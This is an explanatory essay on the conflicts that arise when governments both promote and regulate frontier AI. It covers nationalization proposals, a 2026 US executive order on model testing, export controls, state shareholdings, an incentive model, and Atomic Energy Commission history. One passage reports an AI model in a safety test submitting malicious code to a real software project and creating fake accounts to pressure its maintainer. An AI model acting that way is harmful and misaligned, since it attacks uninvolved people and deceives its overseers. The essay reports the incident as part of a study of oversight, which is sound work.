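# When the state owns frontier AI: conflicts between promoting and regulating

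## What it means for a state to build and regulate the same technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build almost all of them, while governments buy the models, test some of them and write laws for the companies. Nationalization would transfer those companies or their key assets to state ownership, and commentators debated the idea in 2026. The journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Adam Thierer attacked it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The columnist Vikram Khanna, in *Who should own AI?* (2026), thought the state would do better as a referee than as the main player.

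A state that builds and regulates the same technology has to regulate itself. The state can, at least in principle, make a private company stop training a dangerous model, but if the state owns the model, it is unclear who could make the state stop.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask much the same question of laboratories, investors and ministries in *Who Can Say No?*. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the work while that still makes a difference, with those people accountable if they fail to. They also distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, which are now held by different parties with nothing to connect them. State ownership would bring all three into one government, which might connect them. But the people with the authority to stop the work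 might then be the people who most want the technology built.

### Promoters, regulators and agencies that are both

A promoter is a body tasked with getting a technology built and used. A regulator sets safety rules and can stop or punish those who break them. For example, under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty on civil nuclear power, a "regulatory body" has legal authority to grant licenses, and the law must allow for suspending or revoking them.

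Power to stop is the part that matters here, and plenty of oversight bodies lack it. One is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which watches over US nuclear weapons plants. As Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out, the Department of Energy must let the board in and must reply to its recommendations, but need not accept them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.)

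An agency has a dual mandate when the law requires it to both promote and regulate the same activity. The best-known case is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which did both for nuclear power until 1975. Some people use the phrase as a criticism, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency with a "dual mandate" to promote research and share benefits while developing safeguards and monitoring compliance.

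Self-regulation here means that an agency oversees the safety of facilities it owns or runs, although the term usually refers to an industry policing itself. It differs from a dual mandate, under which an agency promotes and licenses other people's facilities, such as power stations. Under external regulation, a body outside the agency holds binding power over safety.

A regulator outside the body that promotes the technology is independent only if its decisions, leaders and budget are also protected from the promoter and, to some degree, from the head of government. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, says in *The Governance of Regulators* that regulators' decisions should be free of bias and conflicts of interest.

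Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. But the treaty covers only land-based civil power plants, so the rule does not apply to facilities that states run for their own strategic purposes, such as weapons factories and submarine reactors. A government that took over frontier AI for national security reasons would be building something closer to a weapons factory than to a power station.

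### Four degrees of state involvement

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* ranks state involvement by how much control the state has. The state first gets to see what companies are doing, then its permission becomes necessary for some of it, then companies and agencies start to work as one operation, and finally the state nationalizes the companies. Ranking involvement by what the state would lose from a halt is more useful for working out who can order one.

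In the mildest case, the state buys private models and tests them. Even then it has some conflict of interest, because it regulates companies that it needs for its own work. But it can change supplier, and a failed safety test embarrasses the company rather than the state.

Owning shares in a company, as the US government has done with the chipmaker Intel, gives the treasury a direct interest in the company's value. The state then has a reason to dislike a halt to the company's work. If the shares carry votes, the state can also use them to push for more care from the inside. Without votes it gains no new power to order a halt, so on safety grounds alone a non-voting stake looks worse.

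The next arrangement is the directed project, in which the state sets the goal and pays contractors to do the work. The state can write safety terms into the contract and end it if the contractor breaks them. But the officials who enforce those terms are also responsible for meeting the deadline. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this sort of public-private partnership as one form a US national project could take, alongside nationalizing the developers and starting a separate government effort.

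The last degree is a state monopoly, in which the government directly controls one program and allows nobody else to work at the frontier. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this may not require taking over any company. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense, a president might direct scarce computing hardware to the government's project and leave everyone else unable to train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is contested. If it were used this way, no private frontier developer would remain for the state to regulate, and any safety rules would be ones the state applied to itself.

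Real arrangements will mix these, and legal ownership can matter less than it seems. A government may hold a veto over releases without owning any shares, or it may own a majority stake and leave the safety decisions to the engineers.

### What ownership could add to safety

One respectable safety argument for state ownership is financial. A company that delays a model loses revenue, and its investors notice. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, entered computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that investors committing capital on this scale have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. A state project would have to defend its budget, but it would not have to earn back its investment by selling the next model.

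A state monopoly would also have no domestic competitors. Companies have published thresholds of dangerous capability at which they would pause, but competition undermines these commitments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's safety policy, which in 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single government project could set its own thresholds and keep to them without worrying that the least careful company would win.

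The race between countries would continue, however, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects it to do some of the same damage, because fear of being overtaken by an adversary may lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when safety tests are inconclusive. The net effect is hard to know. A government that took over AI *because* of a foreign rival would have removed only the weaker of the two pressures, but one that took over after a frightening accident might not be in much of a hurry.

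Expertise is another plausible gain. Frontier systems change quickly, and checking them takes specialist skill and long access to unpublished details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives these as reasons not to rely mainly on governments for audits. A state that built the models would employ the people who understand them, but as builders, so its safety overseers might know no more than before. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the usual federal checkers, the inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, have the technical depth to test such a project's risk management, and recommends a specialized audit team.

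Finally, a state that owns an AI developer can order it to halt, whereas a regulator needs a legal basis and evidence to stop a private company, and may need to win in court. In the design Hastings-Woodhouse sketches, either the president or a junior engineer could halt training at once, with more senior approval needed the longer the pause lasts. This power to halt is probably the strongest point in favor of ownership. The remaining worries are mostly about whether the state would want to use it, or would learn in time that it should.

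### How ownership could weaken it

James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal (1977), in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, took up the general problem of one government agency having to change the behavior of another. They thought it harder than regulating a private firm. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, sets out their reasons:

- **Money.** Federal officials can threaten a private hospital with the loss of Medicare payments. They have no such hold over a veterans' hospital, which Congress funds separately.
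- **Competing goals.** The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, and its mission of supplying cheap electricity to poor people gave it an answer to critics.
- **Means of control.** No agency commands another agency's budget, staff or structure.
- **Mutual independence.** Each agency can find allies elsewhere in government, and most constitutional scholars thought that courts could not settle a quarrel between two of them without breaching the separation of powers.

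By the same argument, a private AI laboratory that broke a safety rule could end up in court, while a state laboratory's violation might be handled in a meeting between two departments, one of which runs the president's favorite project.

Koppell raised good objections to Wilson and Rachal's claim. They discussed only public bodies, so they had not shown that private ones are any easier to regulate. Cutting off a hospital's money is a blunt penalty that officials rarely dare to use. Regulators of private firms also have competing goals. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, struggled to balance airline safety with promoting the industry. Koppell then coded a small number of published case studies and found no dramatic difference between the two kinds of regulation, though public organizations differed in their culture and in how involved courts became. His pilot study described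 the relationship between regulator and regulated but did not measure whether the regulation worked, so Wilson and Rachal's claim remains plausible but unproven. Later statistical studies of many agencies provide more direct evidence.

Any supervisor may have to rely on the organization it supervises for data, access and expertise, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe. State ownership changes that organization's legal position. A defense program may be following the law when it declines to share test results with a civilian safety office, whereas a company that hides them from the government is breaking the law.

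Secrecy also shuts out people who might otherwise notice problems. Outside researchers, journalists and rival firms have no formal power over a private laboratory, but they can study what it releases and complain in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect defense and intelligence systems to leave the thinnest public record, even though mistakes there are the hardest to undo. They propose that governments be allowed to classify the contents of a safety decision but never the existence of a record of it, and that legislatures make funding conditional on this rule. The demand seems modest, and it would not let outsiders judge whether a decision was right.

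The last mechanism is that, even without secrecy or bureaucratic conflict, effort drifts toward results that other people can see. A test score or demonstration can show a new capability, but nobody sees the accidents that successful safety work prevents. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) reports law professor Eric Biber's conclusion that agencies "systematically underperform" on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones, because success on them earns fewer rewards.

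### A model of divided effort

The economic theory behind this comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent to do several tasks. The agent divides effort among the tasks, and the principal sees only noisy signals of how each one went and bases pay on them. Pay therefore makes the agent work harder and also affects which tasks the agent focuses on. The paper's example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect more drilling in basic skills and less time for curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

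Suppose an agent minds how much total effort they make, but not how it is divided between two tasks. The agent will work on both only if a little more effort earns the same in each, since otherwise all of it goes to the better-paid one. If nobody can measure the second task, extra effort on it earns nothing, so a principal who wants any work on it must also pay nothing for extra effort on the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a job that is worthless without the unmeasured part. Among contracts where pay rises in a straight line with measured results, the best is a fixed wage, even if the agent does not mind risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus.

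A made-up example, much simpler than the paper's own model, shows how the drift might look inside an agency. The agency has 10 units of effort and puts *x* into output and *y* into safety. The credit it receives, in budget, promotions and political praise, is

a√x + b√y, with x + y = 10,

where *a* and *b* measure how well each kind of work pays. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. At the best split, the last scrap of effort earns the same on both sides, so a/(2√x) = b/(2√y), which gives

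x/y = (a/b)².

With equal rewards, the agency splits its ten units of effort evenly between promotion and safety. If safety work earns half as much credit because it is hard to observe, the ratio of promotion effort to safety effort becomes 2² = 4, and the split is 8 and 2. Safety effort falls by 60 percent, even if nobody in the agency dislikes safety. At a quarter of the credit, the ratio is 16 and safety gets about 0.6 of a unit.

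How bad that is depends on what safety is worth. If the public values both results equally and adds them up, moving from 5 and 5 to 8 and 2 lowers the total by only about 5 percent. But adding them up is the wrong method if one failure can destroy the value of everything else, which is what people worry about with frontier AI.

Making rewards depend less on output would help, but this is difficult for a state. Civil servants already draw fixed salaries. The credit for output in a strategic program comes from politicians who want a success to announce, and employment contracts can't stop them from giving it.

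The other remedy in the paper is to divide the work. When two agents share many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should have one responsible agent, with the hardest tasks to monitor going to one agent and the easiest to the other. The principal can then strongly reward visible results without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to monitor. This is about the closest the theory comes to an argument for a separate safety agency. But the agent with the hard-to-monitor tasks gets weaker incentives and does less work overall. The result also assumes that tasks can be fully separated, while Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker may always be able to trade care for speed. The engineers who train a model make many of the choices that decide how safe it is, and a separate agency cannot make those choices for them. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on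 Agency Performance* warns that dividing the missions inside one agency can also lead to neglected goals and failures of coordination.

The model also leaves out most of the politics. Its principal wants both tasks done and arranges the jobs accordingly. In a government AI project, the principal may be a president or minister who puts building the AI first, and who also appoints the head of the safety agency and proposes its budget. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) notes that heads of regulators can come under considerable pressure from government as well as from industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a stricter test of independence from NASA, the US space agency, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could endanger astronauts. A safety agency with a clear mandate could still fail that test because the legislature gave it too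 little money to hire people who understand AI models, or because the AI project could choose which test results to share with it.

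## Governments as customers, testers and would-be owners of frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

The US government owns no frontier AI developer, but it already has several of the roles that state ownership would combine. It buys frontier models for its military and intelligence agencies and tests some models before release. In June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models from public use. It also wants American companies to lead the world in AI and has discussed taking shares in them.

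### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that sets up the testing on June 2, 2026. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and officials worried about what hackers might do with it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nevertheless begins with praise for the AI industry and a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation," before turning to national security. Its stated policy is "to promote AI innovation and security." The same officials have to serve both goals, though this falls short of a dual mandate because a presidential order is not a statute and the testing is voluntary.

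Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for new models:

1. Three agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department's standards institute.
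2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer can then release the model to "trusted partners," whom it selects together with the government.

The 30 days therefore run before release to the trusted partners. Some press reports wrongly said they run before release to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't say when, or whether, the public must get the model. A developer and the government could agree to keep it among trusted partners indefinitely. That would suit a government that wanted the best hacking models for itself and its friends as much as one worried about safety.

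An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Media reports credit David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, with persuading him to hold off. Sacks dropped his opposition once the window was cut to 30 days. None of the reported reasons concerned how long it takes to test a model.

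Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order creates no new power to license, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without a statute. But the disclaimer does not remove any powers agencies have under other laws, and a later clause of the order expressly preserves them.

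The choice of testers may matter more than the length of the test. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it would want a model that is dangerously good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies are to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. On June 5 Trump also signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The official who decides whether a model is dangerous therefore works in the part of government that most wants to use it. This need not make the NSA careless, since people who know how to use a hacking tool are well placed to judge what others could do with it. It is less clear that they would object to a model because of the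 harm their own agency could do with it.

CISA has less reason to want the models for offense, but the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, the Brennan Center reports. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that helped people make biological weapons, or that evaded human control, would not count as a covered frontier model if it was only mediocre at hacking.

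A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot check whether officials are following the framework until the administration publishes it.

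### Export controls on Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6

On June 12, long before the voluntary process was ready, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the public version. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently told the bureau about a loophole that foreign adversaries might exploit in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The directive applied to foreign nationals, but in practice it ended all public access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government lifted the controls after what NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) calls intense negotiations.

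Two weeks later, when OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI told officials who the partners were and released the model to them on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release as "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8.

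The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only." Conner also wrote that article, so the two critiques are not independent. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. A request from officials with that power is hard to refuse, so the critics seem right that the system is not voluntary in practice. Their claim that the June 12 controls contradicted the order is weaker, because the order's disclaimer does not cover export control law.

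Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the discretion and secrecy involved. With no published criteria and no clear way to challenge a decision in court, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his own family had invested. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

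The episode is some evidence against the idea that a government which promotes a technology will be too soft on it. This administration had promised to do whatever it took to lead in AI, and it still pulled a leading company's new models. But it acted out of fear of foreign adversaries, which is consistent with wanting to beat them in a race. It might respond differently to a danger it could reduce only by slowing its own country's AI development. It also held no shares in Anthropic and was in a bitter fight with the company, though allies of the administration have denied that the fight played any part.

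### The Pentagon as an unhappy customer

In a contract dispute in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Defense Department not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems. A federal judge concluded that Anthropic's designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, but the dispute was still in court in September.

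Hegseth's position has some merit, since voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but not the managers of a software supplier. Still, the public learned of the disagreement, and a judge ruled on it, because two separate organizations were arguing over a contract. If the Pentagon had owned the developer, engineers with the same objection could have complained to a superior or resigned, and secrecy rules might have kept them from explaining why.

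The June 5 memorandum strengthens the government's position in future disputes of this kind. It allows agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. It also bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of citizens. This covers part of what Anthropic had asked for, but the government initially decides what is lawful.

### From Intel to OpenAI

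In August 2025 the U.S. government took 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) explains that much of the money came from grants already promised to Intel under the previous administration's CHIPS Act. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

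Klaassen reports that the government had bought stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, using a count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* includes pending deals and unexercised warrants (rights to buy shares later), but excludes investments by the International Development Finance Corporation because Congress expressly allowed that agency to buy minority stakes. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, includes the corporation's deals and gives a total of 30 investments worth $26.7 billion. The government publishes no consolidated list.

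By the summer of 2026, the idea of government stakes had reached the frontier developers. Trump told reporters on June 5 that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Axios' *Trump* (2026) also reports that industry advocates had in mind stakes of 1 to 5 percent. The White House did not say how much it wanted or what it would do with the shares. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children.

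Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more drastic bill on June 18. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The Cato Institute (2026) cites law professor Ilya Somin's argument that the transfer would probably violate the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which limits the government's power to seize private property.

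At the start of July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted the other leading developers to contribute too, with a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* called the conversations very preliminary and said a deal would likely need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported on July 6 that Anthropic had held no such talks.

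OpenAI's offer became public while the White House was still deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6 widely. Altman had been promoting the idea for a year, so it cannot have been only a response to the delay. But an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to gain favor with the administration.

As far as public reporting shows, the government had not agreed to take a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. Calls for full nationalization were even further from becoming policy.

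### How a shareholding could affect a decision to delay a model

Suppose officials are deciding whether to hold back a new model for more safety tests. If the delay would reduce the company's value by *L*, and the government owns a share *s*, then the government's loss on paper is

*s* × *L*.

As an illustration, if a delay lowered OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 2 percent, *L* would be about $17 billion. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $0.85 billion, and one with a 50 percent stake would lose about $8.5 billion.

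A loss of $0.85 billion is small for the federal government, and in one respect it overstates how much owning a stake would change the government's financial interest. The government taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so it already has a larger claim on a successful AI company's future profits than a 5 percent stake would give it. If money alone made governments reluctant to delay products, the prospect of tax revenue would already have that effect.

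A shareholding mostly makes the government's financial loss from a delay easier to see. Few people would notice missing tax revenue in 2032, but a fall in the share price is public the same day, and journalists can work out what the decision cost taxpayers. The benefit of the delay is as hard to see as the safety work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Officials who had praised the Intel investment for its returns would find it awkward to cause a loss on the next one.

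Owning part of only one developer would also distort the government's decisions about that developer's competitors. If the government held shares in OpenAI, for example, it would profit when it held back an Anthropic model and customers moved to OpenAI. It could end up too lenient toward OpenAI and too harsh toward Anthropic. Including all the leading developers in the fund would mostly remove this problem.

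The usual answer to such worries is to make the shareholding passive. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. He proposes a ring-fenced public fund, kept away from any ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI. The fund would have capped or suspended voting rights, and either no board seats or seats held by independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate. Independent regulators and courts would enforce safety rules under general laws. *The Shareholder President* describes a partial precedent from 2008 and 2009, when the US government took large stakes in banks and carmakers and Congress helped design protections against conflicts between the government's interests as investor and as government.

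Such rules work only if governments follow them. The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, which opposes government equity in technology companies, gives European examples of governments that did not stay passive. In 2015 France used its long-standing stake in the carmaker Renault to override its board, and the chief executive of Airbus called political interference by the company's government shareholders "a poison."

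Even a fund that kept every promise would have money at stake. Suspending its votes would keep it from directing the company, but its shares would lose just as much value when regulators delayed a model. Owning shares in every AI developer would remove the reason to favor one of them, but the fund would lose money whenever regulators slowed the whole industry. Diversification helps only if it extends well beyond AI. A fund that also owned banks, utilities and hospitals would lose money if a model helped hackers attack them, so its financial interest would be closer to the public's. The Alaska Permanent Fund spreads its money across financial markets, but a fund that only kept the shares AI companies gave it would not have that diversification.

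Dividends create a further problem that no firewall between ministries can solve. Under Sanders's plan, a 10 percent fall in the value of AI companies would eventually cost each American about $100 a year. Voters might accept that for the sake of safety, but they would have a new reason to complain to elected officials about delays.

Sanders does not want a passive fund. His commission could use its votes to slow a company down, but it would also manage the fund that pays everyone's dividend, so it would have something close to a dual mandate. Shareholders normally elect directors and do not vote on individual products, so a company might release a product before the commission could block it.

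A golden share might suit safety better than any of these designs. The US government's golden share in US Steel lets it veto certain business decisions but gives it no conventional economic interest in the company. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto model releases without giving it a financial reason not to use the veto. However, the president might still control the veto, and critics' objections to the secrecy of the current system would all apply to it.

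### Governments that already own AI developers

Kalash mentions that Gulf states are building AI with sovereign wealth. In these states, the roles of owner and regulator already overlap. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched the AI company Humain in 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which reports to him as prime minister, sets national AI policy and enforces the country's data protection law. It also developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model that Humain now offers. In the UAE, an Abu Dhabi government research institute builds the Falcon models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy. He also chairs the AI company G42, in which an Abu Dhabi state fund has invested. None of these developers makes the world's most capable models,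 so they offer little evidence about how a government that both owns and regulates AI would handle a dangerous model. But it is hard to see which official in either country could order a developer to stop against the wishes of the person in charge of it.

### Two investigations, one of them public

A state that runs AI systems will sometimes have to investigate its own accidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which reports that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its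 target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic's own assessment, published the same month, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

The other, far graver case comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

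The institute deserves credit for its openness, since it belongs to the department that promotes AI in Britain, but publishing carried fairly little risk. Nobody had been hurt, and the model that carried out the attack belonged to a private company, which could publish its own account. The Pentagon has to explain the deaths of children in a war, and some of the evidence is presumably secret for good reasons. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that British officials are simply more honest. A military AI project would investigate its worst accidents under the same conditions as the Pentagon. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike, and in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played.

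## The Atomic Energy Commission's bomb tests and uranium mines

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) worked mostly on things the government owned in its early years, though it later became known for licensing private power stations. It made the uranium and plutonium for America's nuclear weapons, tested the bombs and was the only buyer of the country's uranium. A government that ran the only frontier AI project would be in a similar position.

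### The 1946 Act

Congress created the AEC with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after a fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, which the civilians mostly won. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom* that the president appointed five commissioners to staggered five-year terms, while the military got a liaison committee. The Act gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the facilities for making and using it. Some of the most conservative politicians in Congress, who had spent their careers fighting big government, supported this monopoly.

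The AEC put off major work on civilian uses until the weapons program was well established. It could write safety rules, but no outside agency could enforce any against it.

The Act created a category called "restricted data," which covered information about weapons and fissionable material from the moment someone produced it. This information stayed secret unless officials decided to release it. Secrecy soon extended to safety records. A memo on the Department of Energy's website shows that in 1947 declassification staff interpreted "human experiment" to include even routine checks on plant workers who might have received too much radiation.

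Congress left oversight to a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A specialized committee with access to secrets was sensible, since few other legislators knew enough to question the AEC. But the committee also wanted the nuclear program to grow, and it often complained that the AEC was moving too slowly.

### What people near the Nevada tests knew

The AEC began exploding bombs in Nevada in January 1951. It set its own radiation limit for people living downwind. For its workers, it used a limit of 3 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) per thirteen weeks, which came from a private group of experts, the National Committee on Radiation Protection. According to a history on the Department of Energy's website, the AEC's Los Alamos laboratory asked that year for "official but unpublicized authority" to let test staff receive 3.9 roentgens. Both figures were well below the level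 that experts thought would make people sick right away, but the laboratory that managed the tests was privately asking its parent agency to loosen a limit, and no outsider could object.

In a January 1951 handbill, the AEC assured residents that health authorities expected no danger outside the bombing range. On May 19, 1953, after a test called Harry sent heavy fallout toward St. George, Utah, officials asked people there to stay indoors for a few hours, but sheep herders on the open range got no warning.

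Secrecy can't fully explain this. When Kodak complained that fallout was fogging its film, the AEC agreed to tell film manufacturers where to expect it. The AEC could have given dairy farmers the same information.

### The sheep

Harry was one of eleven tests in the spring of 1953. Fallout from Harry and an earlier test, Nancy, reached areas where 11,710 sheep were grazing. That spring and summer, 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. Several of the first veterinarians to investigate thought radiation had contributed. In January 1954 the AEC announced that it had not, and the government later blamed drought, malnutrition and disease.

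The ranchers sued, and in 1956 a federal judge in Utah, A. Sherman Christensen, found in effect that the government had been negligent, because the AEC had not tried to find out where the sheep were. But he accepted testimony from the government's experts that fallout could not have killed the sheep, and the ranchers lost.

Congressional hearings in 1979 brought out new information, and the ranchers went back to the same judge. Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, threw out his own earlier judgment because the government had committed fraud on the court. He relied mainly on four findings:

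- Scientists at Hanford, an AEC site in Washington State, had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. Many of the lambs were stillborn, undersized or too weak to stand, much like the lambs in Utah. The AEC had these results before the trial, but the study it gave the court mentioned them only in footnotes.
- Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who was helping to prepare the defense, sent another veterinarian a "model letter" withdrawing his opinion that radiation had contributed to the deaths. The man signed it with minor changes.
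- The ranchers asked in writing whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report. The government answered that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed.
- Government witnesses testified that the sheep could not have received more than 5 roentgens. Information in an AEC staff report pointed to between 30 and 100.

Christensen found no broad conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. He thought the officials wanted to protect the testing program from court interference.

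In 1985 an appeals court reversed the trial judge by five votes to two. Writing for the majority, Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, argued that the ranchers had been able to get all the data at the first trial and had chosen not to use some of it. The Hanford results were public by 1953. The ewes in that experiment had developed thyroid problems, while the Utah ewes had not, so the experts had a reason to treat the resemblance between the lambs as superficial. Both the people who had supposedly applied pressure and those supposedly pressured had also denied that there was any. The two dissenters replied that an appeals court shouldn't overrule a trial judge on which witnesses to believe, especially when he was the person allegedly deceived. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

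Legally, there was no fraud, and nobody has settled what killed the sheep. Christensen left that question for a new trial, which never took place. Even if it was not fraud, drafting a colleague's change of mind for him was a bad way to find out whether fallout kills animals. The ranchers also lacked experts who did not depend on the AEC, and if the appeals court was right about the data, this was a bigger problem for them than secrecy. This part of the failure came from self-regulation, since the AEC had produced the fallout, investigated the deaths and helped prepare the defense.

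### Radioactive iodine in milk

The tests' largest effect on the public probably came through milk. Fallout contained iodine-131, which settled on pasture, passed through cows and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. Children were most at risk. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, and the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests* (1997) reports that exposure lasted about two months after each of 90 tests. People could have avoided much of it by drinking stored or powdered milk.

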